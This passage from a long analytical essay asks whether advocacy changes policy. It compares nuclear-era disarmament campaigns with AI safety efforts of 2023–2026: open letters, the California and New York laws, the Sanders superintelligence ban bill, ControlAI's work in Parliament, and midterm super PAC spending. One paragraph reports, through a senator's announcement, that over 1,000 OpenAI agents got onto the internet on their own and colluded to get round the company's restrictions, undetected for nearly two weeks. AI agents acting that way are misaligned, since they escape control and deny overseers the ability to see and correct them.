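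The movement did not get a freeze, but its supporters claim two less direct effects. Reagan had been in office for more than a year when he opened talks with the Soviets on long-range weapons in June 1982, at the height of the campaign. In October 1983 he told George Shultz, his secretary of state, that if arms control remained a political issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they abolish nuclear weapons. Four years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

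Each of these has other good explanations. European allies were also demanding talks, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before the campaign began. The 1987 treaty depended heavily on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in Moscow in 1985, when the American movement was already shrinking. The freeze campaign most likely affected when Reagan began talks and how he spoke about nuclear war, but it probably had much less effect on the weapons he built.

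### Historians who credit movements, and a sceptic

Wittner thinks that popular protest did a great deal to restrain the nuclear powers, and that historians who credit deterrence alone overlook it. His strongest evidence is that officials often worried in private about demonstrations they dismissed in public. However, officials who worried about protesters may still have done what they had already planned. A historian who searches a huge archive for signs of a movement's influence will also find them more easily than signs that it had none.

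Jeffrey Knopf argued more narrowly in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest sometimes pushed American presidents to seek arms talks. Protest could threaten a president's support among voters, help critics in Congress build a coalition, or supply arguments to officials who already wanted talks. This account fits both the test ban and the freeze. It also explains why campaigners could get negotiations started and then be disappointed by the treaty, since generals and foreign governments had much more say over its terms.

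In *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004), Marco Giugni compared environmental, anti-nuclear-power and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland from the 1970s to the 1990s. Movements rarely changed policy by themselves. They did better when public opinion and powerful allies supported them at the same time. The peace movements had the least effect. Giugni argues that this is because governments guard national security more closely than other subjects and think they have more to lose by giving way.

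Giugni and Knopf disagree partly because they measured different things. Giugni judged peace movements largely by military spending, which depends on wars, the economy and thousands of separate decisions. The test ban hardly changed military budgets, so a similar study of the early 1960s might have missed it. Knopf looked at whether governments agreed to negotiate, which is easier to influence but does less by itself to reduce danger. Giugni's findings are therefore more relevant to an AI campaigner who hopes to change how much a government spends on its AI programme, and Knopf's to one who hopes to get two governments talking.

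### What states were willing to give up

In a 1986 review of arms control that Tomasik quotes, the political scientist Ted Greenwood found no agreement that had stopped a technology the United States wanted at the time and could build. He thought one agreement might have restrained the Soviets by limiting how many warheads they could put on existing missiles. In 1990 he added that the 1987 missile treaty was arguably more significant, but even that treaty restricted only one use of a technology both sides already had.

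The six campaigns fit Greenwood's finding closely.

| Campaign | Access to decision-makers | Was the government divided? | Visible harm | What the state had to give up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and Szilard, 1945 | Blocked | Hardly | None, since the bomb was secret | A new weapon in wartime | Failed |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Excellent | Yes | None yet | A weapon its rival might build | Failed |
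| Civilian control, 1945–46 | Good | Yes | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Army control, but no weapons | Mostly succeeded |
| Test ban, 1954–63 | Good by the end | Yes | Fallout | Tests above ground | Partly succeeded |
| Biological weapons, 1963–70 | Good from 1969 | Yes | Sheep killed by a nerve agent | A weapon it could do without | Succeeded in the United States |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | Mostly through Congress | Yes | No new harm | All new nuclear weapons | Failed, but may have hastened talks |

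Every successful campaign in the table had access and a divided government, but these weren't enough. The hydrogen bomb's opponents had both in 1949, when even the Atomic Energy Commission's own members disagreed, and they lost. Visible harm seems to explain when people became interested more than whether they won. The test ban came nine years after the fishing boat incident, and only once negotiators had found a version that both militaries could accept.

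The successes and failures differ most clearly in how much military power the state had to give up. This judgment is partly hindsight, because it is easy to call a weapon unimportant after a government has abandoned it. Six famous cases also can't show which condition mattered most, and they leave out the many forgotten campaigns, which is the bias Yudkowsky warned about.

Greenwood's finding is less discouraging for advocates than it first appears. He looked at whether agreements stopped things governments wanted, but advocates can also change what a government wants before anyone negotiates. If Meselson helped convince American officials that germ weapons were a bad investment, his advocacy worked, even though Greenwood's test would count the 1972 convention as an agreement that stopped nothing the United States wanted.

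The form of a ban may also matter. In an extract collected by AI Safety Fundamentals, the military analyst Paul Scharre argues that complete bans have lasted better than complicated rules about how to use a weapon. European armies did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, while attempts to spare civilians from bombing failed because nobody could agree on what the limits were. But armies avoided gas mostly because they feared that the enemy would retaliate with gas. The Biological Weapons Convention was just as simple, yet the Soviet Union violated it from the start because it expected nobody to find out.

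### How AI differs from the bomb

Researchers often use nuclear history to think about AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so and found wide agreement that the two technologies differ in important ways. Hatz argues the comparison is still useful, partly because researchers can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

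The most important difference between these weapons and AI is who builds the technology. Governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, and they were the only customers for biological weapons. Nixon could therefore end the American biological weapons programme with an order. If an American president gave up every military use of AI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could still train more capable models. To stop them, the president would need new law or a very broad reading of existing powers, and the companies could fight back in court and in Congress.

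Private development of AI also gives advocates more people to persuade. Franck and Szilard could appeal only to the US government, and Groves obstructed them. An AI campaigner who fails to persuade the government can still try a company's staff, investors or customers.

Cheng and Katzke saw AI's commercial value as one of the obstacles to nationalising it. That value also makes restraint much more expensive. Few investors lost money when Nixon closed the germ weapons programme. Greenwood asked only whether the government wanted a technology, but businesses and ordinary users also want AI, so an advocate would have to change many more minds before the state stopped wanting it.

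The test ban suggests a way around this: a narrow restriction that removes much of the danger without disrupting the business. Such a restriction is harder to find for AI than it was for fallout. Atmospheric tests were easy to tell from underground ones, but the same training run can produce both a better office assistant and a better AI researcher. A rule against letting AI systems design their successors would target the danger more directly, but companies already rely on AI for much of their research and would lose a lot by complying.

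AI's worst risks are also harder to see than those of nuclear weapons. Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb did before the scientists began lobbying senators, and parents could understand the danger of radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in their children's teeth. The study of early nuclear policy that AI Safety Fundamentals excerpted describes accident risks from AI as more subtle and more dependent on theory. A smaller AI disaster might rouse the public, as fallout on a Japanese fishing boat did in 1954. But the first intelligence explosion to go wrong could also leave nobody to campaign afterwards.

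Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and still destroy its attacker, more bombs add little, which made a freeze on nuclear weapons at least conceivable. Nobody has identified a level at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so governments have less reason to accept a freeze on AI, whether they are ahead or behind.

As Salamon pointed out, an AI that kills everyone would not benefit even the country that built it, which helps the people warning about it. Their case is closer to that of Meselson, who asked officials to think about their own country's interests, than to the case against the hydrogen bomb. But Meselson could point to weapons the army had already tested, and nobody has yet built the runaway AI that officials are being asked to judge.

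## Have AI safety campaigns changed laws and government policy?

Historians can follow Szilard's petition from desk to desk because the army's files are open. Nobody outside government has comparable files on AI policy, so claims that a campaign worked rest on weaker evidence. Attribution means establishing that a policy would have been different without the advocates' effort. A campaign has a good claim to have caused a policy if four conditions hold:

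1. The advocates asked for the policy before officials had started on it.
2. They had access to the people who made the decision.
3. The policy matches what they asked for, especially in details that few others wanted.
4. No rival explanation accounts for the decision as well.

The hardest part of crediting a campaign with a policy change is usually ruling out other explanations, because companies, accidents and elections all influence AI policy at the same time. It also matters whether the campaign obtained a bill or a law. A single legislator can introduce a bill, while passing it requires majorities and normally the consent of a president, governor or prime minister. An introduced bill is evidence that advocates persuaded somebody, but it doesn't restrain any AI company.

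### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed it early on. No leading company paused, and no government forced one to. Three years later Senator Bernie Sanders complained that Congress had done nothing since the letter, according to Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world’s biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026).

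In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In November the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an international AI safety summit and launched the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

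The institute grew out of a government taskforce that ministers had announced more than a week before the pause letter appeared, so its creation after the letters doesn't show that they caused it. The taskforce was originally meant to help British industry as well as to make AI safe. The pause letter asked for new regulators and public money for safety research, among many other things, but the institute can't regulate anyone.

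The letters more plausibly changed the taskforce's emphasis. In June Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth to chair it. Hogarth, an investor, had warned two months earlier about a race to "God-like AI". But there are other good explanations for the change. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, Sunak wanted Britain to lead on something, and company heads had told him about the dangers in person. Interest in safety also faded quickly. By early 2025 the "AI Safety Summit" had become the Paris "AI Action Summit". Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* that the American vice president, JD Vance, announced there that he had not come to talk about safety.

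### A veto in California and two weaker laws

In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which normally means it proposed the bill or helped write it. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode, a youth-led campaign group. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Both houses passed it by large majorities, over opposition from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

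Newsom then asked a panel of academics what to do instead, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency. Wiener wrote a new transparency bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

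| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Time limit for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
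| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Two of its sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, were asking for such a law before Newsom's panel reported, and they worked directly with the bill's author. The final law contains most of what they had settled for by 2025. The strongest rival explanation is that the panel recommended transparency, the leading companies already published safety plans, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Those facts explain why Newsom was willing to sign the bill, but it might not have existed without the sponsors.

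The rules they won remove only a small part of the risk. A company must publish a plan, follow it and report serious incidents, but it may still train and release any model it likes. The campaigns had a high chance of success (p in the leverage formula) because the rules they sought would remove so little of the risk (c).

It is harder to say whether SB 1047 helped. Its veto led to the panel, which gave Newsom a defensible reason to sign a later bill. The sponsors might have won SB 53 a year sooner if they had asked for less in 2024, or Newsom might have accepted it only because he had already refused something stricter. We can't tell which from one state's history.

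The RAISE Act's advocates can claim less credit for its final text. The Secure AI Project worked closely with Bores and Gounardes, and the bill that the legislature passed would have banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul removed that ban. Much of the detail in the version she agreed to came from California's law and from companies that wanted one set of rules instead of two.

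### The fight over state laws

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws, which is called federal pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

AI safety groups had lobbied against the provision, and they got what they wanted. But 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and many child-safety groups had opposed it too. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who moved to strike it, was worried about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations. Any of these opponents might have been enough to defeat it without help from people who fear an intelligence explosion. The contest was also closer than the lopsided vote suggests. Blackburn had just been negotiating a five-year version with the provision's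 main champion, Ted Cruz. When the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to strike the provision.

The advocates also had the easier task, since they only had to stop a change. But their opponents tried again within months. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* describes Trump renewing his call to keep states from regulating AI. Congress left pre-emption out of that year's defence bill. Gizmodo reported that in December Trump signed an executive order against state rules his administration considered overly burdensome, citing national and economic security. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the administration still has to win each case in court.

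States have continued to regulate AI. In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan of his own. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) connects both moves to the 2028 presidential race. Newsom had vetoed outside audits in 2024, so he has clearly moved towards the advocates' position, but his ambitions explain the change about as well as their arguments do.

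### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026 Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

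The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

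A separate part of the bill would ban anyone from developing, owning, funding or deploying an AI system that shows even one of a list of "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people and altering the system's own functions.

Del Schlangen objected in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw products already in use. The sponsors' own press release had said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. People who fear an intelligence explosion may see covering today's models as the purpose of the clause, but it makes the bill far harder to pass than a ban on something nobody has built.

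Some employees of AI companies publicly supported the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the bill, arguing in an ITIF statement (2026) that banning advances in AI would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and lower prices.

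The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it. On 11 November, Casar proposed a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

Advocates called for a ban on superintelligence before Sanders did. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public wanted it. Sanders's position only partly matches the institute's, because he wants a permanent ban. By spring 2026 a British group, ControlAI, had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices.

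The rival explanation, that the AI companies' conduct prompted the bill, is strong. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies heavily on recent accidents, including the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 AI agents had found their own way onto the internet and worked together to get round the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders's office also quoted the companies' promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. It seems likely that the idea of a ban came from advocates and that the companies' conduct prompted legislators to propose it.

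METR may have influenced Casar's narrower proposal. He posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) the day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. METR had not asked for a ban, so any influence would have come from the information it published.

### ControlAI and the British Parliament

ControlAI campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence. In December 2024 it started writing to British politicians it had never met. By May 2026, 125 of them had signed its statement, which describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and asks the government for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. About three full-time staff held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians they met who were not yet supporters signed afterwards. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports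 these figures. Its two writers belong to a volunteer community that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft.

In a comparison with eight other British campaigns, ControlAI ranked among the fastest and cheapest. It gained about 94 supporting legislators a year, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign of similar size, gained about 45. The comparison slightly overstates ControlAI's relative success, because 32 of its 125 supporters sat in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament and about half the rest were in the House of Lords. It therefore gained roughly 46 members of the House of Commons in 16 months. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 in a year, though it began with a wealthy chairman, a friendly press and 61% public support.

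Ministers control most of Parliament's time, so signatures also bring a law closer only if ministers are listening. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. The gap in total access is smaller than those figures suggest, because officials at the prime minister's office also heard from ControlAI, and it aimed mostly at backbenchers.

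ControlAI has been very good at getting Parliament to discuss regulating advanced AI. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March MPs led by Labour's Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In November Davies (2026) reported that Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who had signed the statement, would open the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI.

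The group went furthest with the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. As ControlAI explains in *UK ASI Draft Bill*, it wrote the draft with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. It also showed a full draft to the prime minister's office. Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. The bill targets AI that could seriously damage British security by displacing or bypassing the human authorities in charge. It would also restrict precursors to such AI, create criminal offences and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

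ControlAI almost certainly caused the bill's introduction, since it wrote the text and recruited the MP, but the government has not yet adopted the policy. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and the government seldom supports them. The government had decided against this one before Sobel presented it. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Andy Burnham in its favour (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), but the government did not change its position.

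On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures targeted at national security risks. A month later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. Divisions within government helped the campaigners who won in the nuclear and biological cases, so ControlAI's prospects look better than the refusal alone suggests.

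If Britain eventually regulates frontier AI, ControlAI will struggle to show that it made the difference. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, months before the group sent its first email. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that more than a year later no bill had appeared. ControlAI could claim to have sped up the law, but not to have given the government the idea. Its claim would be much stronger if the law used its own definition of superintelligence, which few other groups have asked for.

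The same problem affects its foreign policy request. The September letter asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. At the end of November he said he would use the presidency to seek his Manchester Compact. The campaigners asked first and had reached his office, but they want a ban on building the technology, while he wants principles about human control. Other governments were also discussing human control of AI by then.

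### Asking a court to stop the companies

Advocates do not need a majority to go to court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity as evidence.

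California's unfair competition law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and it lets judges order a business to stop. But a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. The state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter the practice, which may help groups that have spent years campaigning about AI. They would still need to persuade a judge that training a model is legally unfair, and that a court should settle a question Congress has left alone, which judges are usually reluctant to do for a whole industry.

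The suit could be useful even if it fails, because plaintiffs who get past the early stages can demand internal documents. A court victory would also be unusually easy to attribute to the plaintiffs, because their request, the rival arguments and the judge's reasons would be in the public record. The case was only three weeks old in early December.

### Modest requests or an open demand for a ban

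Steinhauser's refusal to endorse the Sanders bill reflects an old disagreement among people who mostly share the same fears. Some think advocates should ask for things governments already have reasons to want. Others think advocates should say plainly that nobody should build superintelligence, and ask politicians to agree in public.

Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues for modest requests when ministers aren't interested in AI safety. She suggests proposals that reduce the danger and also serve another goal. A government that wants economic growth may pay for AI that speeds up vaccine development, which would help against an engineered virus. One that worries about foreign threats may want its own experts to test models. Almost any government should prepare for an AI-assisted attack on its power grid. Whittlestone insists that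 the other benefit must be genuine, because she thinks advocates shouldn't promote a safety measure under false pretences. She also wants advocates to keep arguing for stricter plans and have them ready for when interest returns.

Some modest requests would change little. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct a federal standards agency to publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, but Common Dreams noted that companies could ignore them. The bill would not legally require a company already racing to automate its research to slow down.

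Whether a campaign for a reporting rule or one for a ban would reduce more risk can depend on very small differences in the ban's chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign for a reporting rule has a 10% chance of success and the rule would remove 1% of the national risk. Its expected effect is to remove 0.1% of that risk. If a ban would remove 80%, a campaign for it has a larger expected effect at a 0.2% chance of success (0.16%) and a smaller one at a 0.1% chance (0.08%). Nobody can estimate a ban's chances that precisely, so this arithmetic can't determine which campaign is better.

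The two approaches may also affect each other. A demand for a ban can make a smaller request look reasonable, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. The British government refused Sobel's bill while exploring narrower measures, and Casar followed his sweeping bill with a narrower one. Both cases fit the theory, but ministers might have considered narrower measures anyway, and Casar also had METR's new figures. Demanding a ban can also make smaller requests look less reasonable if officials come to associate every safety proposal with shutting the industry down.

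ControlAI falls partly on both sides, because it wants a ban but argues for one on national security grounds, which every government cares about. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who signed its statement, argues in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI (Browne, 2026) that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control and that would strip all states of their sovereignty. This resembles Meselson's approach to germ weapons, though ControlAI is asking for much more than Nixon granted.

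### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025, wrote a model law that would have required licences for advanced AI, with independent auditors and emergency powers. Each year it also drew up a list of smaller measures that Congress might actually pass, such as protecting whistleblowers. Its staff had 406 meetings with congressional aides in two years.

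A former staff member wrote after the closure that nobody really knows how much this achieved. Three congressional offices accepted the group's edits to draft bills. One edit gave a safety office more powers, and another protected the financial independence of safety officials. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman, wrote to the heads of AI companies using phrases that echoed the group's questionnaire for candidates. These results are small, but they meet the matching condition well because few others were asking for the same details.

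The immediate cause of the closure was a lack of money. The former staff member said the group was partly to blame because it had hired too fast, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding team members after disagreements about direction. He also thought funders favour research over advocacy. He estimated that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent each year on AI safety, or 2.5%, with a range of 1% to 15%. The group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, counted three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. More than ten fellowships trained people for research, but none did so for advocacy.

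Green-Lowe argued that this ratio is backwards. In his view, researchers already know enough to say that a company should have to consult an auditor, insurer or regulator before it releases a billion-dollar model. But companies gain by hurrying, and only political effort can change that. He also estimated that the average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so good ideas need help to reach Congress.

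According to the former staff member, funders had two main worries. The first was that a weak group would use up time that politicians would otherwise give to a better one. He replied that an aide who has met one advocate is probably more willing to meet the next, and cited a congressman who attended the group's demonstration day and later went to other AI safety events. The second worry was that clumsy advocacy could make AI safety a partisan cause or make a bad law hard to change. He took this more seriously, but thought that AI was entering party politics with or without advocates.

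Readers of the two men's essays disagreed about why funders behave this way. One suspected that donors with financial ties to AI companies are reluctant to fund pressure on those companies, though not out of conscious greed. The former staff member thought it more likely that some donors trust the companies to act responsibly. Another reader pointed out that at least one large donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had supported the group. This counts against a general refusal but doesn't explain why the other large funders had not supported it.

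Another reader defended technical research, arguing that if scientists find a cheap way to make AI safe, companies will adopt it for their own reasons. He thought this was more promising than trying to out-lobby an industry that raises hundreds of billions of dollars. Green-Lowe agreed about technical research but objected to researchers studying policy when nobody is available to promote their conclusions.

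The legislative record partly supports both sides. Advocates helped write California's SB 53, and research alone would not have got the bill to Governor Newsom. But Green-Lowe wanted advocates to concentrate on Congress, because it can overrule the companies and its laws are lasting. Congress has passed none of the strong safety laws advocates wanted, though two states have passed weaker ones.

A low share of spending also doesn't show that the next dollar would do more good in advocacy. That depends partly on whether there are competent people to hire, and the former staff member acknowledged a suggestion that skilled, trustworthy people may be scarcer than money. His group, the Center for AI Policy, spent much of its effort building relationships and drafting laws for use after a crisis. Until a crisis came, even an excellent group doing this work would have almost nothing to show a donor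 who asked for results.

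## Can voters and election money move governments on AI?

The Center for AI Policy spent its money persuading people who already held office. Donors to election campaigns try to change who holds office, or to make politicians afraid of losing it. In the 2026 American midterm elections, AI investors, AI companies and safety advocates all tried this, mostly through super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or attack candidates, as long as it gives them no money and doesn't coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs became a major force after the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). They must name their donors, but a donor can stay hidden by giving through a nonprofit.

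### Two networks with AI money behind them

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws, an idea the Senate had rejected in July. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

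Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, formed a few months later to oppose it. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. The table shows their spending on candidates up to 11 November, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*.

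| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big, $19.7 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC, $18.9 million |
| Republican arm | American Mission, $16.3 million | Defending Our Values PAC, $7.9 million |
| Total | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |

Much of the money on both sides came from people who build frontier AI or own shares in companies that do. Public First is therefore an awkward ally for private advocates. Anthropic has supported rules it could accept, such as California's SB 53. Advocates who want a ban on superintelligence can't count on Anthropic's money to promote one.

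### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher figure, with $19 million from pro-safety groups for Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against him. Bores lost even though, by either count, his supporters in the AI industry outspent his opponents there by about two to one.

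Micah Lasher, the favourite, won with 39% of the vote. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, and told the AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Leading the Future had therefore spent $8 million to defeat Bores, only for another supporter of AI regulation to win. The result was still a loss for Public First, because Bores would probably have made AI his main subject in Congress.

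Bores told The Intercept afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). As the losing candidate, he has an obvious reason to think so, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also credits the industry's spending with making AI more visible to voters. Neither source separates the effect of the spending from that of job losses, new data centres and AI accidents, which were also in the news at the time.

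### November without the crypto money

The most widely quoted figure for the midterms, $250 million, combines spending by AI companies and the cryptocurrency industry. Crypto accounted for $170 million of it, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). That leaves about $80 million for AI, close to the $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats that Stan took from White's tracker.

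The day after the election, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the two industries had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. Three of those defeats involved only crypto money, including the largest, a $64 million attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. AI groups had spent on the losing side in the other six. The next table shows the four largest of those six, and two races where AI groups opposed the candidate who lost.

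| Race | AI money | Purpose | Republican's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million, Leading the Future | For the Republican | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million, Alliance for a Better Future | For the Republican | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000, Public First | For the Republican, in his primary | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000, Alliance for a Better Future | For the Republican | Lost |
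| North Carolina, 1st district | $612,000, Guardrails Alliance | Against the Republican | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000, Public First | Against the Republican | Lost |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, while the Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation. Democrats won all six races and took control of Congress, so groups succeeded only where they had backed the Democrat. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had spent money on the losing side in Alabama.

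The swing towards the Democrats also largely determined the results of groups with no interest in AI, so those results are weak evidence of how well the groups advertised. Across all subjects, 44% of outside spending in decided general-election races went to the winning side, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*. The figure was 3% for the largest Republican group and 100% for the largest Democratic one.

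By the same measure, 69% of the money for lighter AI regulation and 77% of the money for stronger regulation went to winners. Both figures are above the average, mainly because neither side spent much on races it could lose. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

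We can learn almost nothing about the power of money from a high win rate in safe seats. If a group backs 74 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning anyway, about 70 will win even if its advertising has no effect. White found that Fairshake, the main crypto network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Donors may still have good reasons to spend on a certain winner. Kalla and Broockman's experiment showed that donors get meetings more easily, and a senator can be grateful for support even in a safe race.

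### What a lost race can still buy

Election spending can shift votes without changing who wins. A candidate who loses by four points might have lost by seven without the spending, but the result alone can't show that. Spending can also change what the winner promises, or frighten politicians who are not in the race.

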